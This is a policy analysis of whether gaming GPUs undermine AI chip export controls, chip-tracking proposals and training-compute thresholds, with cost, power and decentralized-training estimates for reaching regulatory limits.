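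Nvidia could sell up to 890,000 H200s to China under the licensing policy of January 2026. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that this would raise the country's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. ChinaTalk's figures imply a smaller increase of roughly half, since it counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Matching the speed of 890,000 H200s would take about 2.7 million RTX 4090s. Nvidia's latest forecast does not assume any such sales.

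Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card with the same kind of memory as a gaming card, for China. In 2025 TrendForce expected demand for 300,000 to 400,000 China-version cards. If Nvidia kept each card's total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800, 400,000 of them would equal at most 121,000 H100s by that measure.

Buyers were unenthusiastic about the workstation card. It cost about $7,000, while a grey-market RTX 5090 cost as little as $3,500 and was faster at inference by some measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*. ChannelNews' *Nvidia’s Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push* reports that engineers at large Chinese technology companies said they could easily get other Nvidia RTX products, including some under export control. "RTX" covers both gaming and workstation cards, so it is unclear from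 this which kind they used.

China could have been adding more than 60 percent to its AI compute by renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at 56 percent of the compute inside China. Rentals abroad are now shrinking. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

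The US rule on remote access took effect ten days later. Sellers of Nvidia chips then reportedly told some cloud companies they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). In the same week, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). 1,000 B300s can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 6,800 RTX 4090s.

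Less rental capacity could make gaming cards more attractive, since IAPS listed access to foreign clouds as one reason not to stockpile the cards. But high prices and Chinese import restrictions discourage buying gaming cards, and B300s are a much better replacement for anyone who can get them.

### Do efficient methods defeat the controls?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware controls are failing because Chinese companies still obtain restricted chips through stockpiles, smuggling and cloud rental, and because better software lets them train leading models on permitted chips. They argue that if regulators lower the limits, manufacturers will again build new products just below them, and they cite the RTX 4090 D as one example of such a product.

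Hunyuan-Large is a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's documentation says the company trained it on H20 chips, which were legal to sell in China at the time. The model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers and divided the model's data among many chips to make better use of their memory.

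Gupta and colleagues examined the training code for evidence of the hardware it ran on. The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format from Google that Nvidia GPUs have supported only since 2020. Many gaming cards meet both requirements. But the code also relied on a way for GPUs in different machines to exchange data directly, which Nvidia supports only on data center products. The paper's best evidence is therefore about data center chips and has little bearing on gaming cards. For gaming cards, the paper cites press reports of their use and notes that Nvidia imposes some of their limits through software, which outsiders can change.

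The paper also overstates the H20's speed, putting it at three-quarters of an H100's when it is 15 percent by TPP. Tencent's achievement was therefore more impressive and more expensive than the paper suggests. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, which required about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 30 percent of peak speed, finishing in 90 days would take about 6,300 H20s or 950 H100s.

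Defenders say the controls are meant to impose this extra cost and to reduce the total computing power Chinese companies have. They do not expect the controls to stop China from training any particular model. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that Chinese firms would probably have developed powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

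Efficient methods do not remove this disadvantage, because companies with more chips can use them too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek produced a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost, which many people took as proof that efficiency had undermined the controls. But o1 gave better answers when it had more computing time per question. A company can therefore use what it saves in training to give better answers or serve more users, and still want more chips.

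The evidence on cost favors the defenders. Epoch's figures imply that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. That is three times the $26,000 price of an H100. This comparison overstates the extra cost for inference, because the H20 has more memory and, as ChinaTalk points out, is arguably better than the H100 at running models. Smuggled chips also often cost one and a half to two times their original price. In November 2026, Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Companies would have little reason to pay so much if better software on permitted hardware met their needs.

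The controls have been less successful at limiting quantity. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling and rental account for just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Gupta and colleagues were largely right about leaks, although rental was mostly legal until November 2026. Their argument about efficiency has held up less well.

Even with chips leaking past the export controls, ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's AI compute at only about an eighth. Nobody can say what that share would have been without the controls, which also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that these chips now run popular models and have begun to train them. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind Nvidia for the rest of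 the decade, even if Huawei meets all its targets.

The Whack-a-Chip argument applies to gaming cards best when the workload is small. A company that wants to run an existing model can buy a few cards on Taobao, and US controls have done little to prevent this except raise the price. The published cases of training at the scale of Hunyuan-Large involve data center chips, which Chinese companies have spent heavily to get.

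## Tracking and restricting individual cards

Export controls govern shipments, not what happens to a card after a shop has sold it. To find out where an RTX 5090 goes next, a government would have to follow the card itself. Most proposals for doing this concern data center chips, but any tracking system needs the same four parts:

- an identity for each chip that nobody can easily copy or remove
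- a record of who owns the chip and where it should be
- a way to confirm that it is there
- a response when a check fails

Gaming cards already have serial numbers, usually printed on a sticker. That is enough for a warranty claim, but a smuggler can peel the sticker off. Workshops that double a card's memory may also move the chip to a new circuit board, which leaves the old board's number behind. A secret number that the factory builds into the chip is much harder to remove. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the maker's list of matching public numbers can check the signature. Nvidia builds such a number into the H100.

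### Registries

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a second processor that monitors or limits the main one, inside a casing that detects tampering. It also proposes a chip registry, which would help inspectors find chips to check for tampering and help governments identify who controls a chip used to break a rule. The registry would also help detect buyers stockpiling older chips that lack the second processor.

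They would start with a census of existing data center chips, based on chip makers' records. They expect high coverage, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips and already keep records for export control. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and seven included a registry of chip locations.

Public information is already enough to identify who owns most data center AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones.

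Records for gaming cards become incomplete much sooner. Nvidia sells most GeForce chips to board makers such as ASUSTeK. These companies sell finished cards to distributors, which supply the shops. A shop may record the serial number and the customer's payment, but the customer can resell the card to a stranger for cash, with no record of the sale.

### Location checks

The leading proposal for confirming a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message, or ping. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare the answer in advance. The delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

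Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond proves that the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. The owner therefore can't pass off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Singapore, as long as the chip's number stays secret.

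*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared ways of checking a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favors pings, followed by physical inspections when results are suspicious. Both did better than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail chips in. The report recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. It expects the method to give investigators useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that its weaknesses have received too little attention.

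One weakness of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a delay of about a third of a millisecond, which a server with a good connection might achieve.

Location checks would be much less precise for home PCs, because Wi-Fi and household broadband can easily add 10 milliseconds, which adds 1,000 kilometres to the maximum distance. A card that responds in 15 milliseconds could be anywhere within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That rules out China if the server is in Los Angeles, but not if it is in Seoul, which is only about 950 kilometres from Beijing. Gaming PCs also spend much of their time switched off, for example when their owners are on holiday, so two weeks without a response is less suspicious from a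 gaming card than from a data center chip.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that adding location checks to chips could make the systems that use them easier to attack. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location to the same data takes little technical change. That answer is reasonable for a data center whose operator already collects such data, but less reassuring for a home PC, where the check would open a new channel to a server outside the owner's control.

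### Limits built into chips

A check is useful only if failing it has consequences. Police or customs officers could investigate, or the chip could stop working. In one design, the chip runs only while it has a valid operating license, a signed digital permission that expires after a set time or amount of work. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the issuer could refuse to renew the license of a chip found away from its registered location. Other proposals would limit a chip's speed or how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

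These limits work even where inspectors cannot go, but they give great power to whoever controls them. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that apply equally to every chip from arrangements that let an authority shut down a particular owner's chips. Such arrangements would let one government switch off another country's computers. Applied to gaming cards, they could also disable the PC of someone who moved and forgot to report the new address.

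A limit aimed at AI also has to distinguish AI from games, which is difficult because both use the same arithmetic. Games even run neural networks such as Nvidia's DLSS. A limit on links between cards would be easier to justify, because a gamer needs only one card. Aarne and Petrie mention a small tax on fast networking, or on chips that can run any program, as a cheap way to make new consumer products less useful in clusters.

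In 2021 Nvidia made many new GeForce cards slow down when they detected Ethereum mining, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The limit worked only partly, and for little more than a year, which suggests that restrictions on consumer products don't last long when owners can make money by defeating them. Miners could test new software on their own cards as often as they liked.

Nvidia's restriction on 16-bit training arithmetic has been more durable than the mining limiter, applying to every generation of RTX gaming cards since the first in 2018. Programmers could evade the mining limiter by disguising the one application it was meant to detect, whereas the training restriction slows a whole type of arithmetic regardless of its purpose. Such broad limits are probably the only kind worth considering for gaming cards, and they are acceptable only where gamers don't need the restricted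 capability.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or similar measures for advanced American chips abroad, but as of 5 December 2026 it is not law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not released the combined text by 4 December, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

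*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version of the bill, under which the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The department could choose pings, periodic inspections or another method. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, a problem nuclear inspectors avoid by arriving at short notice.

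In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer requests for comment. Both positions could be honest if Nvidia can track its own data center chips but other members can't track theirs.

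Whether the Act would apply to gaming cards depends on how the final text defines a covered product. If the definition uses the 3A090 classes from the export rules, the Act would cover the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5070. An exemption for consumer products would exclude the RTX 5090 too.

The March version of the bill applies to products that are exported or change hands abroad. It would not cover an RTX 5090 that a shop in Ohio sells to a local gamer. But Nvidia sells the same card in Ohio and Germany, so a mechanism built into the chip would probably be in the cards sold in both places. Read literally, "transferred within a foreign country" could even cover one German gamer selling a card to another. The Commerce Department would have some room to avoid that result, because the bill requires only techniques that are feasible and appropriate.

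### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has started to require tracking without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

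The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch's count, though the new requirement should raise the share.

This requirement applies to cloud companies, so it doesn't cover a gaming card in a home PC. It is less clear whether a neocloud that rented out GeForce cards would have to track them, but renting them out would already break Nvidia's driver license. Nvidia can enforce the tracking requirement because neoclouds want its next generation of chips and will accept some paperwork to get them. It has no such leverage over someone who buys one card every five years. Nvidia could add a location check to a new GeForce driver, but owners could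 keep using the old one.

### A few thousand operators and millions of owners

The table compares the two tracking problems. The inspection row assumes that a visit costs $1,000 wherever it takes place.

| | Data center chips | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | A few thousand operators | Tens of millions of people |
| Chips or cards | About 20 million | About 150 million |
| Typical first sale | Thousands of chips under one contract | One card, often through a shop |
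| Resale | Usually between companies with accounts | Often between strangers, with no record |
| What a registry would reveal | Business sites, many already public | Home addresses |
| Cost of a $1,000 inspection per H100-equivalent | 10 cents at a site with 10,000 H100s | About $2,400 for one RTX 5090 |
| Chips already sold | Most have a known owner | Nobody can recall them |

The number of transfers alone would make a full registry of gaming cards a large undertaking. Manufacturers ship roughly 40 million cards a year. If each card in use is also resold once every five years, that adds 30 million transfers a year, for a total of 70 million changes of ownership, or about 190,000 a day.

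Graphics cards would be harder to track than the hundreds of millions of cars in government registries. Cars use public roads, where police can read their number plates, and their owners usually need insurance. A gamer's graphics card sits inside a closed case in a private room, and a gamer who sells it has no reason to tell anyone.

Automatic location checks would be far cheaper than visits but would produce false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one in 1,000 legitimately owned cards each year, 150 million cards would produce 150,000 false alarms. If smugglers had 10,000 cards and the checks caught all of them, investigators would still have to rule out 15 innocent owners for each smuggled card. At the same error rate, 100,000 data center GPUs would produce 100 false alarms, and a few phone calls could settle most of them.

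The CAIS Action Fund argues that ping-based checks protect privacy, and a location accurate to 20 miles does reveal little about a data center. For a gamer, the registry would intrude more than the checks because it would link a name and address to a card. The checks would add a record of when that person's PC was on. Burglars could also use a leaked registry to find cards at a time when one card costs $7,000.

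Tracking only the most powerful cards would produce far fewer false alarms than tracking every gaming card. About 800,000 RTX 5090s may be in use, so one false alarm per 1,000 cards each year would mean about 800 a year. These cards hold about 3 percent of the computing power in gaming cards, but a buyer building a cluster would want them most. A registry that started with new sales would miss the cards already in homes. New cards sell at roughly 40 million a year, so they would take almost four years to match today's stock of 150 million, and the old cards would still work.

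### Micro Center's declaration

One American retailer has tried something close to a registry of RTX 5090 buyers. In early October 2026, a customer posted on Reddit that the Micro Center in Tustin, California, had made him sign a declaration before selling him a PC with the card. TechSpot reports that the manager also scanned his driver's license and told him the process was two days old.

The form has fields for the buyer's legal name, address, photo ID, phone number and email. A buyer acquiring the card for someone else must name that person and give the intended use. Morales (2026) adds in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* that buyers must disclose where they will install the card. They must also promise that it will never leave the United States. This is stricter than the law, which allows exports of the RTX 5090 to many countries without a license.

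According to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), the declaration follows federal guidance on preventing diversion, but no federal rule seems to require it. A sale between an American shop and an American gamer is not an export. The shop still has a reason to ask, because export law can hold a seller responsible if it knows that a customer plans to ship a restricted product abroad. A signed form helps the shop show that it didn't know, and makes it harder for a smuggler to plead ignorance.

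The reports differ on serial numbers. The form does not record them, according to 凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), a story on a Chinese news portal. But HardverFokusz.hu's *Exporttilalom* (2026) reports that the store manager said the policy made hardware traceable by serial number. Niederste-Berg's *Kein Export, keine Ausnahme* also describes tracing illegally exported cards as the aim.

Both accounts could be true. The form probably has no space for a serial number, but shops often scan the serial number of an expensive product at the till, so Micro Center could match a number in its sales records to a name on a form. Whether Micro Center stores serial numbers outside the form is unconfirmed, and the company had not answered questions from Tom's Hardware, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026).

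Even with serial numbers, the system would not check a card's location. Customs officers who found an RTX 5090 in a suspicious parcel could perhaps trace it to its first buyer, who could say that he had sold it to a stranger. TechSpot raises the same problem with second-hand sales and stolen PCs. Shops can more easily limit how many cards each customer buys. Two Reddit users claimed that Micro Center wouldn't sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who had bought one before. If that is its policy, someone who wants 236 cards, the equivalent of 100 H100s, would need 236 buyers with ID, or other shops with looser rules.

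PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is only selling RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 GPUs* describes a shop in Japan that, before Micro Center's attempt, sold the cards only for domestic use. PC Gamer thought this policy was impossible to enforce. These measures are more likely to slow an opportunistic reseller than an organized smuggling ring, which can pay other people to buy the cards.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

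Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments could probably leave consumer GPUs out of an international system of chip controls, as long as someone made a reasonable effort to prevent stockpiling and to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

They expect governments and major companies to avoid using gaming cards on a large scale, because intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would catch them. As evidence, they note that big companies already avoid the cards for legal and practical reasons, despite their value for money. This fits large Western companies, but smaller operators in China did fill data centers with RTX 4090 Ds. Inspectors would also have to know where to look. Enough RTX 5090s to match 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, far less than the data centers that satellites can reliably find.

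Aarne and Petrie also argue that there are too few gaming cards for a dangerous stockpile, and that a buyer would become more conspicuous as its share of the supply grew. Their argument holds at the frontier of AI, where matching a million H100s would take 2.4 million RTX 5090s, about three times the number that may exist. But a buyer who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would need only about 3 percent of existing 5090s, and could spread the purchases over many shops and several years.

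To catch such buyers, they suggest asking distributors for proof that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. If auditors check a fraction *p* of all cards and a hoarder has *n* of them, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Checking one RTX 5090 in 1,000 would take about 800 checks. A hoard of 2,360 cards would have a 91 percent chance of having at least one card in the sample, and a hoard of 236 would have a 21 percent chance. The idea is cheap and promising, but it fails if the hoarder buys under other people's names, because each sale then looks ordinary.

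Some malicious users would still have a few cards, enough to run or fine-tune a model. Aarne and Petrie don't consider this a significant threat, because secure chips would stop these users from getting the weights of powerful models. This is the weakest part of the argument. Developers such as Meta and Tencent have published the weights of large models for anyone to download, and secure chips can't protect these. Other weights could be stolen. Elsewhere in the paper, Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model might require breaking into only one device. Copies could then run on gaming cards anywhere.

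A further defense is that whoever has the most compute will also have the most capable models and can use them to counter attacks by weaker ones. That may work against a cyberattack, where a better model can find and repair the flaws first. It is less convincing for harms that spread faster than people can build countermeasures, even if a very capable model designs them.

Aarne and Petrie argue that if small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous, restricting gaming cards would do little good. Nobody could recall the existing cards, so malicious users would simply use those, while the rules would burden honest buyers and sellers. This is a strong argument against a sudden ban, but it also implies that waiting makes later limits less effective, since every year adds tens of millions of newer cards that nobody can recall. A government that expects to need limits on consumer hardware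 one day should therefore prefer to build them into new cards early.

On balance, their case supports exempting gaming cards from rules about the most powerful models, where a few cards make no difference. The case extends to rules against a fixed dangerous ability only if that ability stays out of reach of small clusters.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper deals only with specialized AI chips and leaves to later research whether consumer GPUs could be used to violate an agreement. Their principle is that any collection of hardware able to violate the agreement should be under control, so the exemption is safe only if no collection of consumer GPUs could do so.

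Including gaming cards would change their analysis. They rely on every relevant chip going into a monitored facility, which would mean an end to gaming at home. They also count on the scarcity of advanced packaging and stacked memory to make new chips easy to track, but gaming cards need neither. Most importantly, they expect that if governments controlled new chips, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. If gaming cards were still on sale, new hardware would keep arriving outside the system, and governments would have to keep searching for it.

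## Gaming cards and training-compute thresholds

Export controls and registries apply to chips, while a training-compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of hardware. A developer therefore cannot avoid the duties that the threshold triggers by training on gaming cards instead of B300s, but doing so could make the run harder to notice.

### The thresholds in December 2026

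The European Union has the lowest threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and puts it in a stricter class, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

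| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Duties of every developer above it | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish the same report, report incidents within 72 hours |
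| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The EU also has the strongest powers. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

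None of the three laws mentions a type of chip. Unlike TPP, they also count all operations equally, regardless of bit length. An RTX 5090 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer who trains in 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold in half the time.

Regulators still depend on developers to report their training-compute totals. That works reasonably well for companies that sell their models, because customers and competitors would notice a powerful model with no paperwork. A secret group has relatively little to gain from hiding, at least in the United States, because the state laws require developers to publish information but not to get permission, and New York's million-dollar fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Detection matters more in the EU, which can take a model off the market, and it would matter most under an international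 agreement that banned training above a certain size.

### How many gaming cards it takes

The size of a job in card-years follows from the speed of one card:

Card-years = operations needed ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds in a year)

An RTX 5090 can do about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit training. At 30 percent of that speed, it does about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so 10²⁶ operations take about 50,000 card-years and 10²⁵ take about 5,000 card-years. The table uses prices of $7,000 per RTX 5090 and $40,000 per B300. The power figures cover the cards and chips but not the rest of the computers or the cooling.

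| Job | RTX 5090s | Cost | Power | B300s | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ in three months | 20,000 | $140 million | 12 MW | 1,900 | $75 million | 2.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ in a year | 5,000 | $35 million | 2.9 MW | 470 | $19 million | 0.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ in three months | 200,000 | $1.4 billion | 115 MW | 19,000 | $750 million | 23 MW |
| 10²⁶ in a year | 50,000 | $350 million | 29 MW | 4,700 | $190 million | 5.6 MW |

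Nobody could hide a site with 200,000 RTX 5090s. It would hold about a quarter of all those in use, if the rough estimate of 800,000 is right, and would draw more than ten times the power at which satellite imagery reliably reveals data centers. Spreading the work over a year would reduce the number needed to 50,000, but those cards would still draw 29 megawatts and take years to collect quietly.

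Reaching the EU threshold in three months takes 12 megawatts, slightly above the level that satellites can reliably detect. A developer willing to take a year needs only 5,000 cards, well under 1 percent of the RTX 5090s in use, and 3 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. A buyer with $35 million could probably keep such a site unnoticed unless an employee talked. Getting 5,000 cards to work together at 30 percent of their peak speed would be harder.

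B300s would do the same job at about half the price and a fifth of the power. Renting enough B300 time for 10²⁵ operations would cost even less, $9 million to $12 million at $2.26 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, but the cloud company would know who the customer was.

### Training in many places at once

A developer could hide a training run more easily by dividing it among many small sites or by recruiting volunteers. But home connections are far too slow for copies of a model to exchange adjustments after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the delay for an extreme case, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days, so training with 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

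DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains alone for up to 500 steps.
3. It works out how far each weight has moved and sends only those changes.
4. The network averages the changes, applies them to the shared model and sends out the new version.

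Suppose a weight starts at 0.80 and three sites move it to 0.83, 0.79 and 0.84. The changes are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, which average +0.02, so the shared weight becomes 0.82 and all three sites continue from there. (The real method also takes account of earlier rounds.)

If sites exchange changes only once every 500 steps, communication time falls from 5,000 years to 10. Sending each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one cuts that to about 15 months. Sites can also send only the largest changes and keep the others for a later round, or send part of the model while they train the rest.

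These savings come with a loss of efficiency, because the copies diverge while they train separately. Epoch reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would require six times as much arithmetic for the same result. A decentralized developer therefore reaches a legal compute threshold with a weaker model than a centralized one would.

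Memory is a worse problem for gaming cards. Each site in DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one RTX 5090 can train a model of at most 2 billion parameters. Training DeepSeek-V3 this way would take more than 330 cards at every site.

Volunteers with one card each have to divide the model by layers and send intermediate results over the internet throughout the run. This is easier with larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each unit of data. Pluralis, a company that builds such systems, has found a way to shrink the intermediate results by up to 100 times.

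Someone trying to evade detection would probably do best with a handful of sites, each holding hundreds of cards. If the year-long 10²⁵ run were split among eight sites, matching the same model would take about 7,500 RTX 5090s, or 940 per site, after allowing for the lost efficiency. The total cost would be $53 million. Each site would draw about half a megawatt, and its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's.

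Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect searches for hidden hardware to fail before monitoring of known sites does. Their analysis covers single facilities. Splitting a run among several raises the breaking point, because searchers then have to detect sites that each hold only part of the project.

### The largest decentralized runs

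The biggest runs so far have used data center chips:

| Run | Developer | Parameters | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Servers with eight H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | Up to 6 × 10²³ | Data center servers |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | About 5 × 10²³ | Servers with eight B200s |

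INTELLECT-1 used a simple version of the method, in which machines trained for 100 steps between exchanges and sent their changes in 8-bit form. They trained for about 38 minutes and then communicated for 7, so they were computing 84 percent of the time. By Epoch's measure, INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, so decentralization seems to have reduced its ability only slightly.

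Covenant AI finished training its 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the network that trained it. The model scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is impressive for a model trained this way, but far from the frontier.

Smaller projects have used gaming cards. Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers, who could take part with a gaming card because each card held only a slice of the model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes, may suit the cards better. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate attempts at problems while a smaller group updated the weights. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as the updates, and it only required running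 the model. A model of this size takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a few gaming cards are enough to run it.

Prime Intellect, whose purpose is to promote decentralized training, then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. It evidently found this more practical, at least for that model.

### Can such networks reach the thresholds?

Epoch thinks the engineering problems can be solved. Compressing model updates to 4 bits and leaving out most of them would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute. Communicating while training would allow a further fourfold increase in compute. Together, these existing techniques would bring the training run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. Nobody has shown that they all work together at that scale.

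Epoch thinks decentralized training is limited mainly by how much hardware anyone can recruit. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, decentralized runs would take about five and a half years to catch up, so Epoch doesn't expect that to happen this decade.

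Catching up with the frontier is much harder than passing a legal threshold. If decentralized training grew 20-fold a year from 6 × 10²³ operations, it would reach 10²⁵ around the end of 2026 and 10²⁶ in the second half of 2027. Covenant-72B did not show growth at that pace, but a single run three months after Epoch's article is little evidence either way.

Epoch uses two existing networks to judge how far the growth could go. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A training run at that speed would reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU threshold but not California's. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI could fund a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would pass all three thresholds.

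Both comparisons make decentralized AI training look easier than it would be. Folding@home sent each volunteer a separate piece of work, as a mining pool does, so a slow or unreliable machine didn't delay the others. Bitcoin pays its miners, and no decentralized AI project has shown that it could earn enough to pay for hardware on that scale. The Folding@home figure seems the better guide to what volunteers with gaming cards might contribute, although the project reached it only when a pandemic drew in volunteers.

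Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* is more confident, arguing that "no core technical blocker" stands in the way, a conclusion in which the company has an obvious interest. Pluralis and Epoch largely agree about the technology and differ mainly on whether participants will join. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, roughly sides with Epoch.

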